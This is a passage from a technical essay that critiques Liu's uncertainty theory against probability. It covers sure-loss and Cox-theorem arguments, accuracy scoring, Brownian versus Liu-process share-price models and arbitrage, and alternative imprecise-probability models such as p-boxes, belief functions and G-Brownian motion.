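so the expert faces a sure loss whenever M{A or B} is less than M{A} + M{B}. Subadditivity prevents it from being more. The two must therefore be equal, which is additivity. Countable subadditivity extends the result to infinite sequences, so the only uncertain measures that pass Liu's own test are probability measures.

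This is a special case of a theorem by Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is the standard work on one-sided prices. Wheeler (2021), in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, states it for buying prices. In the version for selling prices, a seller avoids a sure loss exactly when there is a probability P for which P(A) is no higher than the price of the ticket on A, for every event A. Duality sets the price of the ticket on not A at 1 − M{A}. So P(A) is at most M{A} and P(not A) is at most 1 − M{A}. The second bound makes P(A) at least M{A}, so the two are equal.

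*Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2018) turns such questions into a search for suitable probabilities, which a computer can do for long lists of bets. The expert's prices are simple enough to check by hand. The price of "not low" means that low demand must have a probability of at least 0.3, and the price of "not high" means that high demand must have a probability of at least 0.2. But the price of "low or high" allows the two a combined probability of at most 0.4, so no probabilities fit these prices.

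Liu could keep his comparison with an oddsmaker if he gave up duality. A real oddsmaker's prices for an event and its negation sum to more than a dollar, and the excess is the commission. An expert who obeys duality sells the pair for exactly a dollar and earns no commission, so the comparison supports subadditivity but counts against duality, Liu's second axiom. Dubois similarly argues in *The limited expressiveness of single probability measures* that prices must sum to 1 because of de Finetti's rule that banker and gambler can exchange roles. Without that rule, each event has separate buying and selling prices, as in Walley's theory.

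### Objections to betting arguments

Another objection is that bets are a poor guide to belief. The sure-loss argument assumes that someone who would pay one amount for a bet and another for a second bet should pay the sum for both. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls this assumption the Package Principle. It can fail when the stakes are large, because a person who has already risked a lot may be less willing to risk more. It is hard to reject when the stakes are a dollar, and Liu's own argument for subadditivity relies on it when the decision-maker buys three tickets together.

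People can also refuse to bet, or never meet an opponent who notices the opportunity. And if someone's prices allow a sure loss, trading in the opposite direction would give that person a sure gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek used this symmetry to build a parallel "Czech Book" argument, which seems to recommend violating the axioms. His proposed repair is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. People with additive prices would then also accept sure gains, so only exposure to sure losses would distinguish them from people without additive prices.

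Another objection is that a rational belief may not match a safe price. Someone who cannot tell whether a complicated logical statement is true might reasonably believe it to degree 0.5. If the statement is a logical truth, pricing a one-dollar bet on it below a dollar leads to a sure loss, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a moderate belief may still fit the person's evidence better than certainty. We also cannot tell from a price how much a person knows, as with the box of red and black balls, and Dubois makes the same point about dice.

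These objections weaken the conclusion that non-additive beliefs are irrational. They do not help Liu's version of the argument, because he accepts the sure-loss test and treats belief degrees as prices. If he gave up the test, he would also lose his betting argument for subadditivity.

### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox published an argument for probability that does not mention bets. Write Bel(A | U) for how believable A is to someone who knows U. Cox made two main assumptions:

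- **Negation:** Bel(not A | U) depends only on Bel(A | U).
- **Conjunction:** Bel(A and B | U) depends only on Bel(A | U) and Bel(B | A and U).

The conjunction rule describes how people reason in steps. To judge whether the regulator will approve the product and the supplier will keep its price, the expert first judges approval, then judges the price assuming the regulator approves. In probability theory, the function for negation is 1 − x and the function for conjunction is multiplication. Cox concluded that if both functions are smooth enough, Bel must be a probability on some scale. For instance, if a person reported the square of every probability, taking square roots would recover ordinary probabilities.

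Liu describes the theorem differently, saying Cox assumed that the truth value of "P and Q" is a twice differentiable function of the truth values of P and Q. He objects that the minimum, his own rule for independent events, is not differentiable where the two values are equal. This assumption would exclude uncertain measures from the start. Liu also sees no evidence that the truth value of a conjunction depends only on the truth values of its parts.

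Liu's account leaves out the condition in Bel(B | A and U), and without it even probability would violate the assumption. On one toss of a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" each have probability 0.5, and their conjunction has probability 0. "Heads" and "not tails" also each have probability 0.5, but their conjunction has probability 0.5. No function of the two separate values can give both answers. Cox's rule can, because given heads, "tails" has probability 0 and "not tails" has probability 1. Liu is right to reject the principle he attributes to Cox, but Cox did not use it.

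Uncertain measure also breaks Cox's conjunction rule for a reason unrelated to smoothness. The rule requires the degree of "A and B" to depend only on the degree of A and the degree of B given A. Suppose approval has degree 0.5, and two suppliers keep their prices with degrees 0.3 and 0.4, all independently in Liu's sense. By the minimum rule, approval and the first supplier keeping its price have joint degree 0.3, while the joint degree for the second supplier is 0.4. Given approval, Liu's rule for conditional belief degrees allows 0 to 0.6 for the first supplier and 0 to 0.8 for the second, and gives 0.5 for both. The two cases therefore have the same degree for approval and the same conditional degree, but different joint degrees.

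Liu would therefore do better to reject the conjunction rule itself. He would then have to explain why two chains of reasoning with equally believable steps can lead to conclusions that are not equally believable.

### Weaker assumptions and a counterexample

Later proofs do not assume differentiability. Jeff Paris's 1994 proof instead assumes that the conjunction function is continuous and strictly increasing, so that a higher degree for either step always raises the degree of the conjunction. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern calls this the only correct, rigorous proof he knows of. Strict increase still rules out the minimum as the conjunction function. If approval has degree 0.5 and the degree of a stable price given approval rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the minimum stays at 0.5. Many would expect belief in the conjunction to rise, but someone who thinks a conjunction is only as believable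 as its less believable step would not.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade showed in 1990 that a measure of belief can satisfy both of Cox's rules, using the minimum for conjunction, without being a rescaled probability.

Paris also needed an assumption that he did not find appealing. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, there must be a series of nested events whose successive conditional degrees come as close to those numbers as one likes. This requires infinitely many outcomes, so the three-state example could never satisfy it. The proof uses the assumption because one can break a conjunction of three events into steps in two ways, and both must give the same answer. If F is the conjunction function, then

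F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

for every x, y and z that actually occur together as degrees of belief. The proof requires this equation for all numbers.

Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, first published in 1999, shows how Cox's theorem can fail when the number of outcomes is finite. He starts from an ordinary probability on twelve outcomes and moves a tiny weight δ from one outcome to another, but only when the available information leaves three particular outcomes open. In the original probability, 3/5 × 5/19 and 3/11 × 11/19 both equal 3/19. After the change, the conjunction function gives (3 − δ)/19 for 3/5 and 5/19, but still gives 3/19 for 3/11 and 11/19. The function can nevertheless be strictly increasing and infinitely differentiable, and Halpern proves that no rescaling turns the altered measure into a probability.

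In the follow-up, Halpern withdraws a charge against Cox, who had seen that the equation must hold for all numbers and had assumed that it does. He doubts that this makes the theorem more convincing, since the equation then also constrains numbers that nobody holds as a degree of belief. Another repair is to add irrelevant events, such as tosses of a fair coin, until the finite problem becomes infinite. A third is to require the same two functions in every problem a person might face. These last two repairs rule out an expert who expresses beliefs only in tenths.

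The counterexample exposes a gap in the case for probability, but it gives little support to uncertain measure. For any fixed information, Halpern's altered measure is still additive, and it never differs from the original probability by more than δ. An uncertain measure, by contrast, can give 0.5 to each of four outcomes when only one can occur. Halpern also writes that he is not suggesting that anyone abandon probability.

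### The accuracy argument

In the third argument, belief degrees are better the closer they come to the truth. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between each belief degree and the truth, summed over the events, where the truth is 1 if the event is true and 0 if it is false. The score is a penalty, so lower is better.

Squaring the difference encourages honesty. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of a forecaster who believes an event to degree 0.6. Announcing 0.6 leads to an expected penalty of 0.24, while announcing 0.65 leads to 0.2425. If the penalty were the plain difference, exaggerating in this way would reduce the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. A scoring rule is strictly proper if announcing their true belief degree is always the only way for a forecaster to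 minimise the expected penalty.

De Finetti found a connection between the squared score and additivity, and in 1998 James Joyce developed it into an argument for probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes Joyce's result: for any measure of inaccuracy that meets certain conditions, if a forecast violates the axioms of probability, some probability forecast is more accurate whatever happens. Predd and colleagues prove this for every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule summed over a finite list of events. They also prove the converse, that no other forecast does at least as well as a probability forecast in every case.

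In the earlier example of approval and the supplier's price, Liu's rule gives 0.5 to each of the four combinations, while a probabilist who considers the events independent gives each 0.25. Exactly one combination will occur, and the penalty for each set of numbers does not depend on which.

| Forecast | Penalty for the combination that occurs | Penalty for the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
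| 0.5 for each | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 for each | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |

The gap grows quickly with the number of events. Over ten years, yearly rises and falls can form 1,024 patterns. An expert whose beliefs follow a Liu process gives each pattern a belief degree of 0.5, for a total penalty of 256. Giving every pattern the same probability results in a penalty just under 1, and giving every pattern 0 results in a penalty of exactly 1.

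The three-state example shows why a better forecast always exists. Each forecast is a point in space with one coordinate per state. The possible truths are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the probability forecasts fill the triangle between them. The expert's forecast, (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), lies slightly off the triangle. The nearest point on the triangle is about (0.567, 0.267, 0.167), and it is closer than the expert's forecast to all three corners. The squared distance falls by only 0.0033 whichever state is true, so a small departure from additivity reduces accuracy only slightly.

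Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, connect this argument to betting. For a large class of strictly proper scores, the forecasts that a rival can beat in every case are the same ones that expose someone to a sure loss. The accuracy argument therefore adds no requirement to the betting argument, but it gives a reason that still applies to people who refuse to bet.

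### Objections to the accuracy argument

Liu's appendix does not discuss accuracy. His minimum rule guarantees only that the error in a conjunction never exceeds the largest error in its parts. He could appeal to that guarantee and score a forecast by its largest error. His rule does better by that standard in the four-combination example. Giving 0.5 to each combination produces a largest error of 0.5, while giving 0.25 to each produces an error of 0.75 on the combination that occurs.

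However, forecasters can improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs. A forecaster who believed each combination to degree 0.25 would do better by announcing 0.5 for all of them. For a single event believed to degree 0.6, the best announcement would be 1, with an expected error of 0.40 instead of 0.48. Liu could not object that this calculation relies on probability, because his own expected value is an ordinary weighted average when a quantity has only two possible values.

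The theorem also depends on how one combines penalties. Predd and colleagues add them across events, which treats all events as equally important. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) discusses a later theorem by Pettigrew, Nielsen and Pruss that does not require the total to be a sum but still requires the score to be continuous.

Some philosophers object to trading accuracy on one question for accuracy on another, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* lists this among the main objections to this style of reasoning. Giving each of the four combinations a degree of 0.25 instead of 0.5 involves such a trade, because 0.25 is further from the truth for the combination that occurs and closer for the three that do not. Someone who cared only about the combination that occurs would do best to give every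 combination a degree of 1, which is useless as a forecast.

A more serious limitation is that the argument does not determine which probabilities to adopt. Assigning 0.4 to one combination and 0.2 to each of the others also beats assigning 0.5 to all four in every case, with a penalty of 0.48 or 0.88. An expert who accepts the theorem knows that better forecasts exist but still needs evidence to choose among them, which the manufacturer's expert lacks.

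Critics of all these arguments need not adopt Liu's theory. In a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Bradley rejects both the betting and the accuracy arguments as proofs that probability is the only adequate model of uncertainty, and recommends representing belief by a set of probabilities, so that an event can have a range of values.

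## The argument that prices cannot follow Brownian motion

Liu's arguments about bridges and bets concern what a person should believe, but he also has an argument about share prices themselves. If it is correct, Brownian motion is the wrong model for share prices even for someone with decades of price records.

### Liu's paradox

In the standard model, the logarithm of a share price X(t) follows Brownian motion with a trend. Rearranging the model's equation gives the Brownian change over a short interval Δt in terms of observed prices:

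ΔW = (ln X(t + Δt) − ln X(t) − (e − σ²/2)Δt) / σ

In his 2013 survey, Liu points out that a real price is a step function that stays constant until someone trades at a new price, then jumps. Suppose a price changes 100 times in a week, and the week is split into 10,000 equal intervals. In 9,900 of them, the price change is exactly zero. Changes in Brownian motion are Gaussian and take any exact value with probability 0, so they would not repeat one value in 99% of the intervals. Liu concludes that no stochastic differential equation of Itô's type can describe a real share price, and he suggests using uncertain differential equations instead.

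The observation is correct, but probabilists had rejected the exact Gaussian model long before, so the dispute is over what should replace it. Benoit Mandelbrot's *The variation of certain speculative prices* (1963) argues that price data contradict the model even when it is applied to the logarithm of the price.

### Coarser time scales

Most people who use Brownian motion for prices treat it as an approximation over days or longer. Suppose the 100 jumps in Liu's example come at random times and have independent Gaussian sizes. The price then has a 99% chance of staying the same over one of the 10,000 intervals, but only about a 1 in 500 million chance over a whole trading day, which has 20 jumps on average. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 3 for a Gaussian. For the price changes in this example, it is 303 over one interval and 3.15 over a day.

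A probabilist who needs to model the short intervals can use the jump model, which predicts the 9,900 unchanged intervals. Geman, Madan and Yor use richer models of this kind in *Time changes for Levy processes*, where prices move only by jumps and small jumps are more frequent than large ones. In another approach, Clark tied price movements to the rate at which people trade in 1973, as Bossaerts, Ghysels and Gouriéroux recount in *Arbitrage-Based Pricing When Volatility Is Stochastic*. Liu's example is therefore a reason to choose a different random process rather than to give up probability. His survey mentions an uncertain stock model with jumps, so his own school has made the same change.

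Liu anticipates the reply about coarser scales and answers that Itô's calculus works at the smallest scale, and that the extra term in Itô's formula comes from assuming normally distributed changes there. But the term does not need a normal distribution. If a price of 100 rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, it ends at 99. The missing 1% is half the sum of the two squared changes, which is the correction Itô's term makes.

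Any path whose squared changes add up to more than zero needs such a correction, including Liu's jumping price. Intervals in which the price does not change add nothing to the sum, and the 100 jumps add the same amount however finely one divides the week. On the path of a Liu process, the sum would shrink to zero as the intervals got shorter. *Itô calculus without probability in idealized financial markets* (Vovk, 2011) proves, without using probabilities, that typical price paths have a squared variation even if they jump, as long as the jumps are not too large. "Typical" here means that if the squared variation did not exist, a trader could make unlimited money while risking only one dollar.

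### The paradox applied to the Liu process

Liu's replacement, the geometric Liu process, faces the same test. Its equation gives

ΔC = (ln X(t + Δt) − ln X(t) − eΔt) / σ

which again takes one value 9,900 times, although ΔC has the continuous distribution N(0, Δt).

Liu has a possible defence, because an uncertainty distribution does not determine the belief degree of an exact value. In the construction from credibility measures, with a log-drift of 0.05 and a log-diffusion of 0.2 per year, the belief degree that the price stays exactly the same over one interval is 0.39. By the minimum rule, the belief degree that it stays the same over all 9,900 intervals is also 0.39.

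The defence does not cover the jumps. If the 100 jumps are independent and equally large, each is a tenth of the standard deviation of the weekly change. For models with the same weekly standard deviation, each jump is 10 times the standard deviation for its interval under a Brownian model and 1,000 times under a Liu model. Neither process has paths that can jump, so Liu needs the reply he rejected, that his model is meant for longer periods.

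A later argument in this literature is that Brownian paths move too fast, because they have no speed limit over short intervals. This conflicts with the first argument, that prices jump. A jump takes no time, so the average speed of a jumping price also grows without limit over ever shorter intervals around the jump.

Residual tests, such as the one on the dollar–yuan exchange rate, avoid this problem by using weekly data, but they are evidence against only the equation tested.

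### How fast the spread of prices grows

Over weeks and months, the two models predict clearly different variance ratios. The variance ratio is the variance of price changes over q periods divided by q times their variance over one period. For Brownian motion, it is 1 for every q. If the standard deviation grows in proportion to time, the variance over q periods is q² times the one-period variance, so the ratio is q.

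In *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, Lo and MacKinlay (1988) applied this test to the logarithms of US share prices over 1,216 weeks, from September 1962 to December 1985. The table compares two-week with one-week changes. Some values are calculated from the correlation between successive weekly changes, since the two-week ratio is approximately 1 plus that correlation.

| Series | Variance ratio, two weeks |
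|---|---|
| Brownian motion | 1 |
| Portfolio of the smallest fifth of companies | 1.42 |
| Index that weights all shares equally | 1.30 |
| Portfolio of the largest fifth | 1.14 |
| Average of 625 individual shares | 0.97 |
| Spread in proportion to time | 2 |

The index results reject Brownian motion at all the usual significance levels, but they are much further from a Liu process. At sixteen weeks, the ratio for the equally weighted index was about 2, compared with 1 for Brownian motion and 16 for a spread that grows in proportion to time. When Lo and MacKinlay started from four-week changes, they mostly could not reject a random walk even for this index, whose ratio of eight-week to four-week changes was 1.15. For individual shares, which Liu's equation describes, the departures from 1 were too small to be significant.

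Shares that trade rarely may cause part of the excess in the indexes. News reaches the prices of large companies before those of small ones, so the index keeps moving in the same direction. In Lo and MacKinlay's simple model of this effect, a weekly correlation of 30% would require about 30% of shares to go a week without a trade. They conclude that infrequent trading cannot explain all of the excess.

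In *Market Liquidity, Capitalization and the Random Walk Behavior of Stock Prices*, Yilmaz (2004) extended the weekly data to September 2003 and calculated the ratios over moving windows. Prices tended towards a random walk as companies became larger and their shares easier to trade, although this relationship weakened. So active markets, if anything, moved closer to Brownian scaling.

### Smooth prices and riskless profits

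In 1984, Harrison, Pitbladdo and Schaefer proved that a continuous price with finite total variation allows arbitrage in a frictionless market, where people can trade at any moment without costs and can borrow and sell short freely. Arbitrage is a chance of profit with no risk of loss. A geometric Liu process is such a price, because its paths are continuous and travel only a finite distance up and down.

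The trading strategy is simple, and Vovk and Shafer (2018), in *A game-theoretic derivation of the √dt effect*, give a version that needs no probabilities. Suppose a share costs $20 and the interest rate is zero. The trader always holds 2 × (price − 20) shares, so a price below $20 calls for short selling. If the trader adjusts the holding after every small price change,

profit = (final price − 20)² − sum of the squared price changes

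On a smooth path, the last term shrinks to zero as the adjustments become more frequent. The trader then makes $25 if the price ends at $25 and $16 if it ends at $16. If the price moves away from $20 and returns, the trader breaks even because they held the same number of shares at each price in both directions. For a Brownian price without a trend, the sum of the squared changes does not shrink to zero. Its expected value equals that of the first term, so the strategy only breaks even on average.

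Traders can also exploit too much roughness. In *Continuous-time trading and emergence of volatility*, Vovk (2007) measures roughness by an exponent that is 1 for a moving Liu path and 2 for a Brownian one. He proves that a trader can profit from any continuous price that moves at all unless its exponent is 2. Vovk (2009) adds that typical continuous price paths behave like Brownian motion if one measures time by accumulated squared variation instead of by the clock. These results give a reason to expect Brownian roughness without assuming Gaussian data, but they apply to continuous prices, and real prices jump.

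Vovk and Shafer also checked how much the strategy would have earned on 19 securities. For each one, they divided the square of the total price change by the sum of the squared changes. This gives the factor by which a trader who had correctly guessed that sum in advance would have multiplied the starting capital. For the S&P 500 index over 10,254 trading days from 1960 to 2000, the factor was 8.25. A perfectly straight price path would have given 10,254. The index itself rose 24-fold, and for all 19 securities, holding the security would have earned more than the strategy. Vovk and Shafer consider the calculation of limited value because it ignores interest, but prices were clearly far from smooth enough for easy profits.

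Trading costs weaken the objection. If the share rises steadily from $20 to $25, the trader buys and later sells ten shares, and a charge of 0.1% on each trade reduces the $25 profit by about 48 cents. But if the price returns to $20, the trader loses the charges, so the profit is no longer riskless. Patrick Cheridito showed that a minimum waiting time between trades also removes arbitrage under fractional Brownian motion, another process that otherwise allows it.

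This defence is awkward for uncertain finance, whose models often assume an ideal market. For instance, *Valuation of Equity Warrants for Uncertain Financial Market* (Shokrollahi, 2018) models a firm's value as a geometric Liu process but assumes no transaction costs and perfectly divisible securities.

### No-arbitrage theorems for uncertain stock models

Researchers in uncertain finance have theorems of their own that seem to rule arbitrage out. The best known is by Yao and appears in Liu's textbook. It calls a portfolio an arbitrage if, at some later time and after discounting for interest,

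- the belief degree that the investor has at least the starting wealth is 1, and
- the belief degree that the investor has more than the starting wealth is above 0.

This is the usual definition in probability theory with M in place of P. Yao's theorem gives a condition for ruling out arbitrage among several shares driven by several Liu processes. Suppose two shares are driven by the same process and the interest rate is 2%. The first share has log-drift 0.06 and log-diffusion 0.2, and the second has 0.12 and 0.4. An investor buys $1 of the second share and sells short $2 of the first. The disturbances cancel, because 0.4 = 2 × 0.2, and the investor earns 0.10 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.02 a year above interest, with no risk. This arbitrage is impossible only if the shares' log-drifts in excess of the interest rate are proportional to their log-diffusions. A single share has no other share to be compared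 with, so the geometric Liu process is free of arbitrage under the theorem.

The smooth-price strategy contradicts this. Applied to the discounted price, it never leaves the investor with less than the starting wealth, and it leaves more whenever the discounted price ends above its starting value, an event with a positive belief degree. The strategy is therefore an arbitrage by the theorem's definition.

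Yao's theorem holds only for investors who decide in advance what fraction of their wealth to hold in each share at each time. The proof treats the logarithm of discounted wealth as a normal uncertain variable. Liu's calculus guarantees this when the fractions are set in advance, but not when they depend on the price, as they do in the smooth-price strategy. In probability theory, the standard no-arbitrage theorems allow investors to react to the market, with limits on how much they may lose along the way.

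Definitions of arbitrage also differ outside uncertainty theory. Zheng (2004) compares the standard probabilistic principle with a purely game-theoretic one called coherence. The Liu price would satisfy a rule that banned only strategies that gain money on every possible path, because the smooth-price strategy gains nothing when the price ends where it started. Uncertain stock models could adopt such a rule, but it would permit a free chance of profit, which Yao's definition is meant to exclude.

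### Prices and beliefs about prices

Liu's paradox, the variance ratios and the arbitrage argument all concern how prices move rather than what people believe about them, and some of the literature conflates the two. Shokrollahi writes that many empirical studies found that a firm's value does not behave randomly and that investors' belief degrees often influence it. Shokrollahi supports this with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Shokrollahi (2022) repeats the claim.

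Investors' beliefs surely influence prices, but Kahneman and Tversky's finding about how people choose between gambles does not imply that changes in a firm's value obey the minimum rule. Even if every investor reasoned as Liu recommends, their trades would produce a series of prices, and anyone could measure how its spread grows with time.

Even if there is evidence that prices scale like Brownian motion, a forecast's range may need to widen faster than the square root of time, because the forecaster may not know the trend. Variance ratios cannot measure this ignorance because calculating them involves subtracting the average change first.

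Suppose the logarithm of a price follows Brownian motion with a yearly standard deviation of 0.2, and an investor estimates the trend from 25 years of data. The estimate has a standard error of 0.2/√25, or 0.04 a year. Over the next 25 years, the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.2 × √25 = 1, and the error in the trend contributes 0.04 × 25 = 1. At longer horizons the trend error dominates, so the investor's uncertainty grows almost in proportion to time, as in a Liu process, even though the price follows Brownian motion.

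## Other ways to represent ignorance about a changing quantity

An investor can estimate a trend from past prices, but the manufacturer has only the expert's forecast of 10,000 units a year. Let X(t) be the number of units by which cumulative sales after t years exceed that forecast, so X(0) = 0. The trend in X is the expert's yearly error, which could be positive or negative and has a standard deviation of 2,000 units. In Liu's model, X(t) = 2,000 × C(t), and the belief degree that X exceeds 10,000 after five years is 0.14. Several other methods address the same question without uncertain measure, and the simplest use only ordinary probability.

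### A straight line with an unknown slope

Suppose one number Z is drawn from the logistic distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and X(t) = 2,000 × Z × t. At each time, X(t) has the same distribution function as in Liu's model, so the probability that X exceeds 10,000 after five years is also 0.14.

The two models also agree about joint events that set only upper limits or only lower limits on the quantity. For example, each upper limit at a given time sets a maximum slope for the line, and the line stays below all the limits if its slope is below the smallest of these maximums. The joint probability is therefore the smallest of the separate probabilities, which is Liu's minimum rule. The models agree about first hitting times for the same reason. The line reaches 2,000 within a year only if Z is at least 1, which has probability 0.14, the same value that Liu's extreme value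 theorem gives.

A straight line with an unknown slope and a Liu process differ in how they treat changes of direction. Under the line model, if sales beat the forecast in the first year, they also beat it in the second, so a good year followed by a bad one has probability 0. Under the Liu process, that sequence has a belief degree of 0.5. The line therefore matches the beliefs of an expert who expects steady sales at an unknown level, and the Liu process does not, even though both give the same forecast for any single date.

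The line is too rigid for real sales, however. One month of sales would reveal the slope exactly, and with it the whole future.

### Brownian motion with an unknown trend

A more realistic model adds fluctuations:

X(t) = μt + σW(t)

Here μ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, independent of W. The variance of X(t) is σ²t + τ²t². The fluctuations partly cancel over time, so their term grows only in proportion to t, while the error in the trend keeps accumulating and its term grows with t². The two terms are equal at t = σ²/τ². With τ = 2,000, σ = 1,000 and t in years, this happens after three months, and the trend term is larger from then on.

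| Horizon | Standard deviation, Liu process or straight line | Unknown trend with fluctuations | Fluctuations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 167 | 333 | 289 |
| 1 year | 2,000 | 2,236 | 1,000 |
| 5 years | 10,000 | 10,247 | 2,236 |
| 10 years | 20,000 | 20,248 | 3,162 |

The range of this model's forecasts widens like that of a Liu process over years, but it also allows for ordinary fluctuations in the first month. The model also gives plausible results for changes of direction. The next table shows the four ways sales can compare with the forecast in the first two years.

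| First year, second year | Liu process | Straight line | Unknown trend with fluctuations | Fluctuations alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above, above | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Above, below | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Below, above | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Below, below | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The probability that X ever reaches 2,000 is 0.55, and the probability that it ever reaches 500 is 0.67. A Liu process gives a limit of 0.5 for both levels, and Brownian motion without a trend gives 1. The model can therefore help set a reserve, because a larger reserve protects against the fluctuations but not against a bad trend.

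The forecaster needs two numbers instead of one. If the expert states a variance V₁ for one year and V₅ for five, then τ² = (V₅ − 5V₁)/20 and σ² = V₁ − τ². Rounding can distort the results. An expert who rounded standard deviations of 2,236 and 10,247 to 2,000 and 10,000 would imply that σ is 0. A question about the first month separates the two sources better, because fluctuations dominate in that period.

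The model also assumes that the unknown trend stays constant. If tastes may shift, the forecaster can let μ drift over time, but this requires specifying a third number.

### Lower and upper probabilities

If the expert cannot choose a single distribution, theories of imprecise probability allow a set of them, called a credal set. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Suppose the expert's best guess for the trend becomes a range from −1,000 to 1,000 instead of 0, while τ and σ stay the same. The probability that X exceeds 10,000 after five years then lies between 0.07 and 0.31.

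In betting terms, the lower probability is a buying price for a one-dollar ticket and the upper probability is a selling price. Coherent prices must do more than avoid a sure loss. As *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) explains, someone who will pay 25 cents for a ticket on each of two outcomes should pay 50 cents for a single ticket that wins if either occurs. Stating a lower price for that ticket is incoherent even if it causes no loss. Coherent buying prices for bets with any payoffs correspond one-to-one to closed, convex sets of probability models, by the Lower Envelope Theorem as stated in *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025).

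This framework can also express ignorance about dependence. If sales beat the forecast with probability 0.5 in each of two years and nobody knows how the years are related, each of the four possible patterns, such as a good year followed by a bad one, has a probability between 0 and 0.5. Liu's theory assigns each pattern 0.5, the top of that range.

A probability box, or p-box, is a simpler kind of set. It contains every distribution function that lies between a lower and an upper curve. For X(5), the curves are the Gaussian distribution functions with means of −5,000 and 5,000, and they give the same range of 0.07 to 0.31. But the box also contains distributions the expert never had in mind. Some of them give a probability of 0.37 that X(5) is exactly 0, although every distribution in the original set gives this event probability 0. Like Liu's uncertainty distributions, p-boxes give much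 better answers about thresholds than about short intervals.

P-boxes are useful when a forecaster adds quantities whose dependence is unknown. Suppose the excess in each of two years is logistic with a standard deviation of 2,000. The probability that the total exceeds 4,000 can be anything from 0 to 0.28. Liu's theory gives 0.14, the midpoint of that range.

### Belief functions and possibility theory

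The theory of belief functions, or evidence theory, gives weight to sets of outcomes instead of single ones. In early design work, specialists often know little about a quantity and offer a guess, which is why *Robust Mission Design Through Evidence Theory and Multi-Agent Collaborative Search* (2012) uses the theory for space missions. The manufacturer's expert might reason as follows:

- With weight 0.5, the product resembles an earlier one, and the trend lies between −1,000 and 1,000.
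- With weight 0.2, a competitor will withdraw, and the trend lies between 2,500 and 5,000.
- With weight 0.3, neither comparison helps, and the trend could be anywhere from −5,000 to 5,000.

If the trend is steady, X(5) exceeds 10,000 when the trend exceeds 2,000. Only the second set lies wholly above 2,000, so the event has belief 0.2. The third set lies partly above 2,000, so the event has plausibility 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Belief and plausibility are the lowest and highest probabilities that fit this evidence, and the gap of 0.3 is the weight the expert has not committed for or against the event.

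Dempster's rule combines separate pieces of evidence by multiplying their weights, intersecting their sets and rescaling after discarding contradictions. Suppose a survey supports a trend above 2,000 with weight 0.6 and is uninformative with weight 0.4. Combining it with the expert's evidence raises the range to 0.54–0.71. The rule assumes that the survey and the expert are independent sources. Cuzzolin also notes that updating by Dempster's rule gives ranges inside those from applying Bayes' rule to every probability in the corresponding set, so the extra precision needs its own justification.

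If the sets are nested, plausibility becomes a possibility measure and belief becomes a necessity measure. One can construct the Liu process C(t) from a possibility measure by giving each path a possibility that depends only on its steepest slope. The event that X(5) exceeds 10,000 then has possibility 0.28 and necessity 0, and Liu's 0.14 is their average. A good year followed by a bad one has possibility 1 and necessity 0, which average to 0.5.

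A forecaster could leave out the averaging and keep the Lipschitz paths and the minimum rule. Possibility and necessity are coherent upper and lower probabilities, so someone who sells tickets at the possibility and buys them at the necessity never faces a sure loss. The range of 0 to 1 also shows that the model contains no information about changes of direction, which is hard to see from a belief degree of 0.5. However, each event now needs two numbers, and a decision-maker who wants a single number must choose it some other way.

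### G-Brownian motion

The main alternative to the Liu process among non-additive processes is G-Brownian motion, which Shige Peng of Shandong University developed for measuring financial risk. It starts from a "sublinear" expectation, which need not be additive. Peng (2011) shows in *G-Gaussian Processes under Sublinear Expectations and q-Brownian Motion in Quantum Mechanics* that such an expectation is always the largest expected value over some family of ordinary probability models.

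For G-Brownian motion, the family contains every model whose volatility stays between two bounds, σ₁ and σ₂. The volatility may change at any moment and may respond to the past. To find the largest expected value u of a payoff, one solves

∂u/∂t = G(∂²u/∂x²), where G(a) = σ₂²a/2 if a is positive and σ₁²a/2 if it is negative

The worst case uses the high volatility where u curves upwards and the low volatility where it curves downwards.

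Suppose X follows such a process with volatility bounds of 1,000 and 2,000. The upper probability that X exceeds 10,000 after five years is 0.017, compared with 0.013 if volatility were constant at 2,000. The upper probability is higher because volatility can stay at 2,000 while X is below 10,000 and fall to 1,000 when X is above it. Both figures are far below 0.14 because the spread of X still grows with the square root of time, even when volatility is uncertain. G-Brownian motion in its basic form therefore describes a different kind of ignorance from the expert's.

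A generalised version adds an uncertain trend. *Characterizations of processes with stationary and independent increments under G-expectation* (Song, 2013) describes its change over a period of length s as √s ξ + sη, where ξ represents the uncertain volatility and η the uncertain trend. The two terms resemble those in σ²t + τ²t², but the trend now has bounds instead of a distribution, and it can change at any time. If the trend stays between −2,000 and 2,000 and the volatility is 1,000, the probability that X(5) exceeds 10,000 lies between almost 0 and 0.5.

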